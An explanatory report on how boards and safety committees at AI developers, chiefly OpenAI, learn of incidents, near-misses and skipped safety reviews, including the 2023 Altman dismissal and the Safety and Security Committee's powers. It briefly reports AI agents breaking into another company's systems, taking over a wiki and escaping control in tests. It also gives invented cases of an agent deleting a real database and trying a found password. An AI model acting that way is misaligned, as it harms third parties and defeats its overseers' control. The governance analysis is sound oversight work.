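# What boards and oversight bodies learn about incidents and near-misses at AI companies

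## What a board can know about incidents

Part of the job of an AI developer's board of directors is to oversee how managers handle the risks of the systems the company builds. Directors can only do this if they find out what has gone wrong, and most of what they find out comes from those managers.

Two accounts from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how much a board's apparent access to information can vary. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023, said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", a committee of directors, and said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls.

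Neither account settles what OpenAI's directors know. Toner was one of the four directors who fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on what she said. The 2026 statement comes from OpenAI itself and gives no date for the committee's first briefing. The question is also ambiguous, since "the board knew" can mean several different things.

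### Who oversees, and what they depend on

Shareholders appoint the board, which then takes part in strategic decisions and monitors management on their behalf, as Wayne Guay, who studies corporate boards, explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Many of the members are independent directors. They have no job in the company, and Guay compares them to watchdogs. (A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors serve its stated mission instead.)

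A board committee is a smaller group of directors who oversee one subject, such as the accounts or, at some AI developers, safety. When the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management at the company.

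A trustee body is further removed from the company than the board is. Its members do not direct the company, but they have some power over the board, such as choosing directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has that power at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The term "oversight body" covers boards, board committees and trustee bodies, but not committees of managers, whatever they are called. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, consists of the company's own safety leaders and advises management, so a warning that has reached this group has not yet reached the board.

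Independent directors work part-time. They meet the managers every few weeks or months and read the papers that the managers send them beforehand, while the managers are there all week with access to the staff, test results and internal messages. *How Boards Can Be Better*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about boards after failures in the financial industry, points out that nominally independent directors often depend on management for information about the things they have to assess, including management's own performance. The article uses the term "information asymmetry" for the difference between the information managers have and the information they present to the board.

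More hours would not close the gap entirely, because managers and outside directors may also want different things. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005) models a board made up of insiders, who know the company, and outsiders, who bring other knowledge. In the model, their interests diverge, so neither side chooses to tell the other everything it knows. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a manager who believes a product is safe but expects nervous directors to delay it has a reason to keep the briefing short.

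A partial remedy is for directors to hear from managers other than the chief executive. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition*, start from the idea that the chief executive acts as an "information gatekeeper" and that putting other managers on the board gives outside directors more sources of information. They found that companies with a larger share of insiders on the board tended to have chief executives with lower pay and less influence, although the benefit shrank as the number of insiders grew. These are correlations, and they concern pay and influence, not safety failures. The mechanism still seems likely to apply to safety, because a director who hears from both the head of safety and the chief executive can notice when their accounts differ.

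Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017) argue in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, an article for the governance magazine Board Agenda, that outside directors are useful partly because they know less than managers do. They reason that managers who must account for themselves to people who know less have to spell out what they would otherwise leave implicit. This is plausible, since explaining a project to an intelligent outsider often exposes flaws in it. But the benefit depends on what reaches the board's agenda. A manager who explains a safety test to the board may discover that the test was poor, but only if someone puts the test on the agenda.

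### Incidents, near-misses and process failures

Whether the subject comes up depends partly on what kind of event it is. Suppose that a developer is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's behalf. (The developer and its troubles are invented.)

An incident is an event in which an AI system or a safeguard fails and harm or unauthorised effects follow. For example, a customer on an early trial tells an AI agent to work only on a test copy of a database, and the agent deletes the real one.

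A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, sometimes because someone stopped it in time. For example, an AI agent in internal testing might find a password in an old log file and try it on another company's server, but fail to get in because the password expired the day before.

A process failure is a required safety step that staff skipped, did late or misreported, whether or not harm followed. For example, suppose a developer's policy requires a test, before every release, of whether the model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A team that is short of time runs the test on last month's version of the model and records the requirement as met.

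The owner of the deleted database is outside the developer, knows what happened, will want compensation and may go to a court or a newspaper, so managers have a strong reason to tell the board first. They don't have that reason to report the expired password, because nobody outside knows about it. The misapplied weapons test is even harder to notice, because nothing alerts anyone when a test fails to run on the right model, and most of the people who know about the mistake are the ones who would have to explain it.

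Definitions can widen this gap without anyone intending it. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew up a vocabulary for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. In their scheme an "AI incident" requires actual harm, which can mean

- injury or harm to people's health;
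- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category in which Perset and Aranda include near-misses. *Name it to tame it*, a shorter OECD explanation of the same terms, says their purpose is to help regulators in different countries work from common reference points.

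That is a reasonable purpose, and the OECD terms do cover near-misses, but as "hazards" rather than "incidents". If a manager promises the board a list of "all AI incidents" and uses the OECD's definition, the manager will leave out the expired password in good faith. It is debatable whether the weapons test counts even as a hazard. A manager who has since seen the released model pass would probably say no, but the developer released that model without knowing whether it was dangerous.

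The omission matters because a near-miss and an incident can have the same causes. In the password case, the agent was willing to use a credential that nobody had given it, and it could read the log file. A one-day difference in the expiry date would have made the event a break-in. A board that hears only about completed break-ins learns about weak safeguards after someone else has been harmed.

Directors cannot read everything. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit over OpenAI's testing, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. A committee that received 80 write-ups of equal length might well overlook the few that mattered most, so someone has to sort them. But if managers do all the sorting, directors cannot see what was left out and have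 to trust the managers' selection.

### Four tests of visibility

Visibility is the degree to which an oversight body learns of incidents and near-misses in a form it can use. It depends on the answers to four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

1. Did management tell the body? A footnote on the fortieth slide hardly counts. The answer can also be "no" when nobody has hidden anything. A warning has to pass from the engineer who noticed the problem to a team leader, then to an executive, and only then to the directors. This upward passing of a warning is escalation, and any of these people may decide that the matter is too small to pass on.
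2. Did the body have a right to be told? The right may come from the law, from a committee's charter or from a contract. A chief executive who briefs the directors generously out of habit can drop the habit, perhaps in the very month when the news is bad.
3. Did the body hear in time to act? What counts is the next decision, more than the number of days. A report that arrives two days after a failed test is late if the release went out on the first day. A report that takes a month may be early enough if the release is six weeks off.
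4. Could the body check what it heard? Directors might look at the original test records, question staff without their managers in the room, or hire an outside investigator.

According to a corporate governance study quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review, a board's ability to oversee an ordinary company similarly depends on the "quality, timeliness and credibility" of its information. Credibility is the hardest of these for an AI developer's board to judge, because few directors could tell from a summary whether a safety test was any good. Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI, and every other AI developer, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Directors are much closer to the company, but a director who hears everything from one executive has little more to go on than a careful reader of the company's blog.

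### Power and publicity

The hypothetical developer has a safety committee of four directors, any three of whom can block a release. They meet on a Thursday to discuss a release planned for the following Monday. A slide lists all required evaluations as complete. One director asks a sharp question about the deleted database and gets a good answer. Nobody mentions that the weapons test ran on last month's model, and the committee lets the release go ahead.

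This committee has the authority to stop or change things, and it might well have used it if anyone had brought up version numbers. An outsider who read the committee's charter would find strong oversight on paper but couldn't tell that the members had voted on a false statement. The executive who presented the slide may have believed the ticked box, so the slide doesn't prove dishonesty.

An oversight body can also be well informed but have no power to act. For example, a developer could set up an advisory council and brief it fully on every near-miss, but give it no power to delay a release. The council's members could then only argue or resign.

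Public disclosure of an incident does not show when, or whether, the board learned of it. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further disclosures and a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information on all the incidents it knew of. The directors may have heard about these events months before the public or the state did, on the same day or not at all.

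Boards deliberate in private and seldom publish their minutes, so a briefing may have taken place even if no public document mentions it. A board may also learn of an event only once it is public, as Toner says the directors did with the ChatGPT launch.

### A right to ask and a duty to tell

An information right is nearly useless to someone who doesn't know what to ask for. Suppose the invented committee's charter lets it demand any document and question any employee. That right wouldn't help the committee on the Thursday before the release, because a director would have to ask which version of the model the team had tested, and a director who thought to ask that would already half suspect the answer.

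A reporting duty puts the burden on management, which must tell the oversight body about defined events without waiting to be asked. If the charter had obliged the chief executive to report any required test that staff had not completed on the release version, management could not honestly have presented the slide as written.

The effect of such a duty depends on its wording. A duty to report "serious incidents" would not have covered the weapons test, because no harm followed, and it would not have covered the expired password either. Managers also make the first decision about whether an event fits the definition, so a vague duty leaves them with much the same discretion as before.

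A committee that has only a right to ask for information can get some of the benefit of a duty to report by making a standing request for a table before every release. The table would list each required test, its date, the version of the model tested and the name of the person who ran it. Directors could then notice a wrong version number without already suspecting a problem. They would still need to know which tests the policy requires, and someone would have to check the table against the original records now and then, because the team could fill it in wrongly.

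## What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024), and gave no examples. Employees threatened to quit, Altman returned in less than five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Helen Toner, lost their seats.

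She gave examples six months later on a podcast, The TED AI Show. In the transcript published with Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she says that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch, that Altman gave it inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he did not disclose his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. Journalists have since described two more episodes from around the end of 2022, one involving safety approvals for features of the then-unreleased GPT-4 and the other involving a test of the model that Microsoft ran in India.

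Several of the people involved have also testified under oath, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Musk sued the company, Altman and others, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner and two former OpenAI executives to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The executives were Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, who had also been a director, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict could not settle whether Altman had told the board the truth on any particular occasion.

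### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner said that "the board was not informed in advance" of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's return, replied in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed she kept revisiting these issues. He did not dispute that the directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

The claim rests on the word of a director who was there and who later lost her seat in a fight with Altman. But inventing it would have been risky, because Adam D'Angelo, who served on the board with her and stayed after Altman came back, could have contradicted her.

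A fairly good innocent explanation is that hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT's launch to matter. Bloomberg describes the launch as relatively quiet, and inside the company ChatGPT was called a "low-key research preview". Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, has pointed out that developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. On this view, managers were adding a chat window to a model that was already for sale, and it did not occur to them to tell the directors.

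Management's silence about ChatGPT is striking if the board discussed products in detail that autumn, but much less so if it met rarely and mostly looked at the accounts. OpenAI has not published the minutes that would show which it did. Even if managers left ChatGPT out simply because they thought it was unimportant, that would still be a concern, because it would mean the board heard about releases only when managers judged them important, and the managers misjudged one of the most successful launches in the history of software.

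### Which GPT-4 features had approval

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review AI systems before release. It was not a board of directors. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and that building AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test for safety. DSB approval therefore did not prove that a product was safe. But whether the DSB had approved a product was a matter of fact, and a director could ask to see the paperwork.

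*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book on Altman by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. By this account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes a second account, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the *New Yorker*. They date the meeting to December 2022 and say that Toner asked for documentation. Two features turned out to lack approval: one that let customers "fine-tune" the model (train it further for their own purposes) and one that deployed it as a personal assistant.

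The two versions are consistent, since if one of the three features was approved, two were not. Their agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems, because both may come from the same former directors. The DSB's records would settle the matter, but they are not public. For now, the account relies on reporting by experienced journalists about a document they say exists.

Even if the reporting is right, it does not show that Altman lied. A busy chief executive might hear "the DSB has looked at the GPT-4 features" and repeat it as "the DSB has approved them". The directors were misinformed either way, and they found out because Altman's assurance was specific enough to check. If he had said instead that the safety staff were comfortable with GPT-4, Toner would have had no document to ask for.

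### The test in India

At about the same time, Microsoft released GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated the model. This process failure caused no known harm, and it is the best supported of the episodes. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described it under oath at the Musk trial, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still fairly weak.

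Campbell's evidence establishes that the test happened before the review, but the main sources on whether the board heard about it are again Hagey and the *New Yorker*. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarises Hagey's account, says that nobody mentioned India during a six-hour board meeting, and that one of the directors then heard about the test from an employee in the hallway. Farrow and Marantz identify the director as Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and say that the employee asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them that the skipped review "was kind of completely ignored".

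It is unclear whether Altman knew about the test when he briefed the board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the *New Yorker*'s findings as saying that OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time. This summary is second-hand and should be treated with some caution. If it is right, and the leadership still did not know on the day of the meeting, Altman cannot have been concealing the test. The failure would then have occurred below him, because at least one employee knew about the test and thought it serious enough to call a breach, but the news had not reached him. If Altman did know, he did not tell the board about a skipped safety review during a very long meeting.

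McCauley also testified. She said she was concerned that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which also names the India test as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Her sworn testimony supports the general complaint about candour, but the account of the hallway scene still depends on the journalists' reporting.

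OpenAI's directors could dismiss their own chief executive, but they had no authority over the Microsoft staff who ran the test. When two companies share a safety review, it can fail at either one, and the directors of one company may have nobody who is obliged to tell them what happened at the other.

### Safety processes "on multiple occasions"

Toner's broadest claim is that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, which she said made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes were working. She did not list the occasions, but the GPT-4 approvals would be one. The obvious place to look for others is the material Sutskever sent to other directors in the autumn of 2023.

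Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, also report his complaint that Altman pitted executives against one another. Lawyers at a deposition read from a 52-page document, while Farrow and Marantz describe about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text. These may be largely the same material, counted differently. Some of the material was photographed from a screen with a phone, apparently so that company devices would not record the copying. Sutskever sent it all as disappearing messages.

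Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memos, say the memos allege that Altman deceived executives and directors about internal safety protocols, but contain no single piece of conclusive evidence. Semafor quotes their description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", many of which would look minor in isolation. Sutskever testified under oath about writing the memo and about his opinion of Altman, but his testimony does not prove each allegation in the memos.

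Murati gave the most precise sworn evidence about a safety process, as reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the DSB as a precaution. When the lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

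Farrow and Marantz report that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that the check is recorded in a Slack message, in which Kwon told Murati he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative told the reporters that the matter was "not a big deal". This is partly fair, since the model did go through review.

However, Murati's account is about what Altman told an executive, while the former directors' complaint is about what he told the board. Her account makes the complaint more believable, because someone who misdescribes a safety requirement to his chief technology officer may well do the same to part-time directors. But it doesn't add another instance to Toner's list, and it isn't fully independent of the Sutskever memos, since Murati had supplied some of the material for them. She also told the court that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related",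 and she criticised the board's decision, which she said had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Other evidence concerns Altman's character more than any particular safety process. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 jurors watched recorded testimony from a former director about a "toxic culture of lying". Toner testified that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause. Fortune (2025) cites an *Atlantic* article by the journalist Karen Hao when discussing doubts that Murati raised about Altman as a leader. This evidence helps explain why the directors stopped believing Altman, but it gives little information about which safety facts they had wrong.

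Some of what the board was told may also have been unintentionally wrong, because managers may not have noticed GPT-4's weaknesses themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an early outside tester of GPT-4 recalls that most of OpenAI's own team were not yet using AI intensively when the model was new.

An insider on the board is of limited use to the outside directors while he is afraid of the person he would be informing on. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and he was both a senior manager and a board member throughout that year. He was therefore the kind of second source that Boumosleh and Reeb have in mind, and he eventually acted as one, since Toner said the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided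 in her. But other executives opened up to the directors only in October 2023, and Toner said they had not felt comfortable doing so before.

### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned the fund, while he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman's ownership of the fund is not in dispute. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to set it up, that it meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. In 2024 it transferred control to someone else. OpenAI's account, if accurate, answers the suspicion that Altman was quietly making money from the fund, but not Toner's complaint that he should have told the directors he owned it and didn't. Her statement is the main public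 evidence that he didn't tell them.

Directors decide how closely to question someone partly by what they think he stands to gain, so the fund is relevant here even though it has no direct connection to incidents or safety tests.

### How Altman and the new board answered

Under questioning by Musk's lawyer, Altman disagreed with testimony that he was dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He acknowledged to Farrow and Marantz that he had tended to avoid conflict too much, especially early in his career. That tendency would explain some of the complaints, since a manager who dislikes conflict may tell two executives what each wants to hear. It does less to explain the complaint about the DSB approvals, because whether those approvals were given is a matter of record.

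Sue Yoon, another former director, partly defended Altman's motives, arguing that he was able to convince himself of his own sales pitch and was not a Machiavellian villain. She also described the board as junior people outmatched by their task. A more experienced board might have routinely asked for the DSB's paperwork.

Musk's side was asking the questions at the 2026 trial, and OpenAI has also argued that his lawsuit is primarily an attempt to undermine a competitor of his own AI company. This is a reason to be cautious about how the trial testimony was selected, but Toner had made her claims publicly two years earlier, without Musk's help.

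Taylor's 2024 reply to Toner relied mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired to examine the events of November 2023. The review concluded, in Taylor's words, that the old board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as reasons for the decision. Taylor added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

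OpenAI published its summary of the review in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal.

Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard who joined the board alongside Taylor, wrote with him in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of close contact with the company. They were responding to an article there by Toner and McCauley. Their account deserves some weight because they were doing the job Toner used to do. But it covers the months after Altman's dismissal, when he had every reason to be careful with his board, and it doesn't show how he treated a different board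 in 2022.

No written report on the review is available. Toner and McCauley complained in their article that OpenAI had not shown a report to "employees, the press or the public". Farrow and Marantz later reported, citing people involved in the investigation, that the lawyers never wrote one and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor said the briefings had left no need for a formal written report.

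People involved in the review disagree about its quality. Some of the lawyers called it independent, careful and comprehensive. One employee who spoke to the investigators thought they cared only about the days around Altman's dismissal and not about his longer record. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return received the oral briefings on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge denied it. If that person is right, some of OpenAI's current directors may know little more than the public does about why their predecessors stopped trusting Altman.

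### Does the review contradict Toner?

Toner says that Altman misinformed the board about safety, and Taylor says that the dismissal was not about safety. Both can be true, because Toner is describing what the directors were told and Taylor is describing why they acted.

Suppose a bank's directors dismiss the chief executive for telling them that the bank has passed audits it has not. If they did so because they could no longer believe him, an investigator could truthfully report that they did not act out of concern about the bank's solvency, even though he had misinformed them about the audits.

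Toner similarly disputed the speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board, Hetzner reports. She said the directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". The reason the old board gave in 2023 also concerned candour. Taylor and Toner therefore seem to agree that the directors had not discovered a dangerous product. The "breakdown in trust" in OpenAI's summary is roughly what Toner describes, but the summary does not assign blame.

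The review is evidence against the stronger claim that Altman hid a serious hazard from the board and the board removed him for it. It may also be a reason to give the safety claims slightly less weight. If the directors had thought the misinformation concealed real danger, they would probably have told the lawyers, and product safety would probably appear among the reasons for his removal.

The disagreement is over how bad the conduct was. WilmerHale concluded that it did not require dismissal. Someone could accept all of the former directors' claims and still agree, on the ground that a few inaccurate briefings call for better procedures rather than a new chief executive. Because there is no report, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers looked into the DSB approvals or the India test.

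The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Toner said that employees feared the company would collapse, that some were about to make a lot of money from a share sale, and that others were afraid of retaliation. She is an interested party, but Sutskever's behaviour supports her claim about the fear of collapse. He had accused Altman of lying but still signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien report. His signature did not mean that he now thought Altman had been candid.

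### What the board did hear

OpenAI's board did hear about at least one actual incident, though the former directors' claims can give the impression that it heard nothing.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

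Managers told the directors about the intrusion while Toner and McCauley were on the board, more than a year before the public learned of it. This supports the view that Altman's management did not hide things as a general policy. The support is only moderate, because once the executives had decided to tell the whole staff, they could hardly have kept the intrusion from the board. It is not publicly known how many weeks passed between the discovery and the briefing.

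Directors also heard directly from staff. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, wrote to board members that the company was putting product and revenue ahead of everything else. McCauley emailed her fellow directors that they should increase their scrutiny.

UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, published in autumn 2026, relays an article by the broadcaster NDTV based on five informed sources. It reports that employees warned both management and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They worried that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, where staff could see the technical details of projects they did not work on, and that a foreign government might therefore obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about competing with Google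 and Anthropic than about protecting the technology.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large repository does not contain critical information such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI thus defended its security but did not address what the board heard in 2022, and the sources are anonymous, so the account remains unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the directors who complain of being misinformed had received at least one substantial warning, and how they responded to it also matters.

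Management told the board about the hacker's intrusion, which was an incident. The board learned of two process failures by other routes. It heard about the missing DSB approvals because a director asked for documents, and about the early test in India because an employee spoke up in a hallway. Three events are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the expectation that managers report break-ins more readily than skipped steps.

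### What follows if the claims are true

The claims do not all point to the same weakness, and they would not all have the same remedy.

If Altman did not tell the board about the Startup Fund, the board was wrong about how independent one of its members was. That would not mean the directors missed a safety event. The ordinary remedy is a register of interests that somebody checks against public filings.

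If the directors were not told about ChatGPT before its release, that would show that OpenAI could release a major product without their knowledge. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. The remedy is to require that the board be notified of every release, including those managers consider minor, because managers misjudged what was minor in this case.

The India test suggests that employees could know about a skipped review without the board hearing of it through any official route. A more honest chief executive might not have helped if he had not heard of the test himself. The board lacked a channel through which the employee in the hallway could have reported the breach without happening to meet a director.

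The claim about the GPT-4 approvals is the most serious of the specific claims because the directors received a false statement about a safety check, rather than just lacking information. It came from the person best placed to know, while they were considering the features the check was supposed to cover. If Toner had trusted the statement, the board would have gone on to discuss GPT-4 believing that the DSB had cleared all three features. Her request for documents showed that the statement was false, but she made the request only because she happened to doubt it.

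Repeated inaccuracy would be worse than any single instance, because a director who has caught two errors has to doubt even the accurate briefings she did not check. Toner called Altman the board's "main conduit to the company", and in 2023 the directors' other sources were mainly a handful of frightened executives and whatever documents they thought to request. OpenAI has since created the Safety and Security Committee and a whistleblower line, which could give directors other sources.

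## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is entitled to know

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand information from OpenAI's managers and stop a release. The public documents are much clearer about those powers than about what managers must tell the committee without being asked.

### From advisers to an independent committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, about six months after Altman's return. Its task was to make recommendations on safety and security to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to examine the safety practices of the company he ran.

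Several of the chief executive's employees sat on the committee with him. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) lists the heads of preparedness (the work of testing models for catastrophic risks), safety systems, alignment science and security. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also joined. The outside directors could therefore question the people responsible for the tests directly, but they would have had to do so in front of the chief executive. Toner had said that in 2023 executives were uncomfortable talking to the board about him.

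The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) reported the results and announced that the committee would become an independent board oversight committee. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member, and none of the members worked for OpenAI.

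This made the committee more independent, but it also removed the in-house experts. OpenAI promised "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams" instead. That could be nearly as good if the committee chooses whom to speak to and can do so privately, but it is much less useful if an executive picks the representatives and sits in. OpenAI didn't specify in the post which arrangement it meant.

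OpenAI also promised the committee briefings from its leadership on safety evaluations for major releases, and reports on models after release. The committee and the full board could together delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. When OpenAI made these promises, the committee had already reviewed the evaluation results for o1, which OpenAI released that month, and the company's criteria for launching it.

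### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint the company's directors. It held about 26 percent of the company's value, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and set conditions before allowing it.

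California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which an OpenAI lawyer signed for the nonprofit. Under it, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, and the two must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority.

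The memorandum traces the committee's authority to a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before the public announcement. The consent is the closest thing the committee has to a charter, but the memorandum quotes only a small part of it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by lawyers and policy specialists at two advocacy groups, asks OpenAI to publish the full consent. The report also points out that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract that contains the approval right, including whether it is still in place. The attorney general is entitled to a copy.

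Delaware's terms are similar. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit also gets access to the company's employees, models and tools. Not For Private Gain cites Delaware's statement of no objection alongside the California memorandum and matches each of the main terms about the committee to a Delaware paragraph.

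Access to employees could be very useful for oversight. The California memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. On a natural reading, the committee could ask for an engineer to spend a month comparing test logs with the summaries that directors received.

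There is no public sign that it has done anything like this. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain criticizes this answer for overlooking the nonprofit's oversight role. The criticism may be a little harsh, since the question was about research, but an oversight committee of part-time directors with no staff of its own will struggle to check much.

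### What Kolter can see as an observer

Kolter is a director of the nonprofit but not of the company, so the memorandum gives him, as the SSC's chair, the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything managers regularly share with that board, plus anything else they share with it about AI safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a shorter version of the entitlement, "all director information regarding safety and security".

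As an observer, Kolter has no vote, but he can hear things that nobody thought to bring to the SSC. For example, managers might raise a break-in with the company's required Audit & Risk Committee as a legal or financial problem before anyone has described it as a safety problem, and Kolter can attend that committee's meetings. He can also notice if managers give the company's directors and the SSC different accounts of an event.

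This term is weak because it entitles him only to what managers tell the company's board. If they don't tell the board about a near-miss, the term gives him no right to hear about it. Attending the board's meetings also would not protect him from an inaccurate statement like the one Toner describes about the GPT-4 approvals.

The right also belongs only to the chair. This has mattered little so far because, when Not For Private Gain wrote its report in September 2026, every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board and so received the board's papers anyway. The drawback of this overlap is that those directors owe duties to both organisations. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on how the duties fit together.

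The attorneys general of both states require a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. That director would be free of that conflict but, unlike Kolter, would have no right under the memorandum to observe the company's board meetings. He or she would depend on what Kolter passed on and what managers brought directly to the SSC.

### How a test result travels

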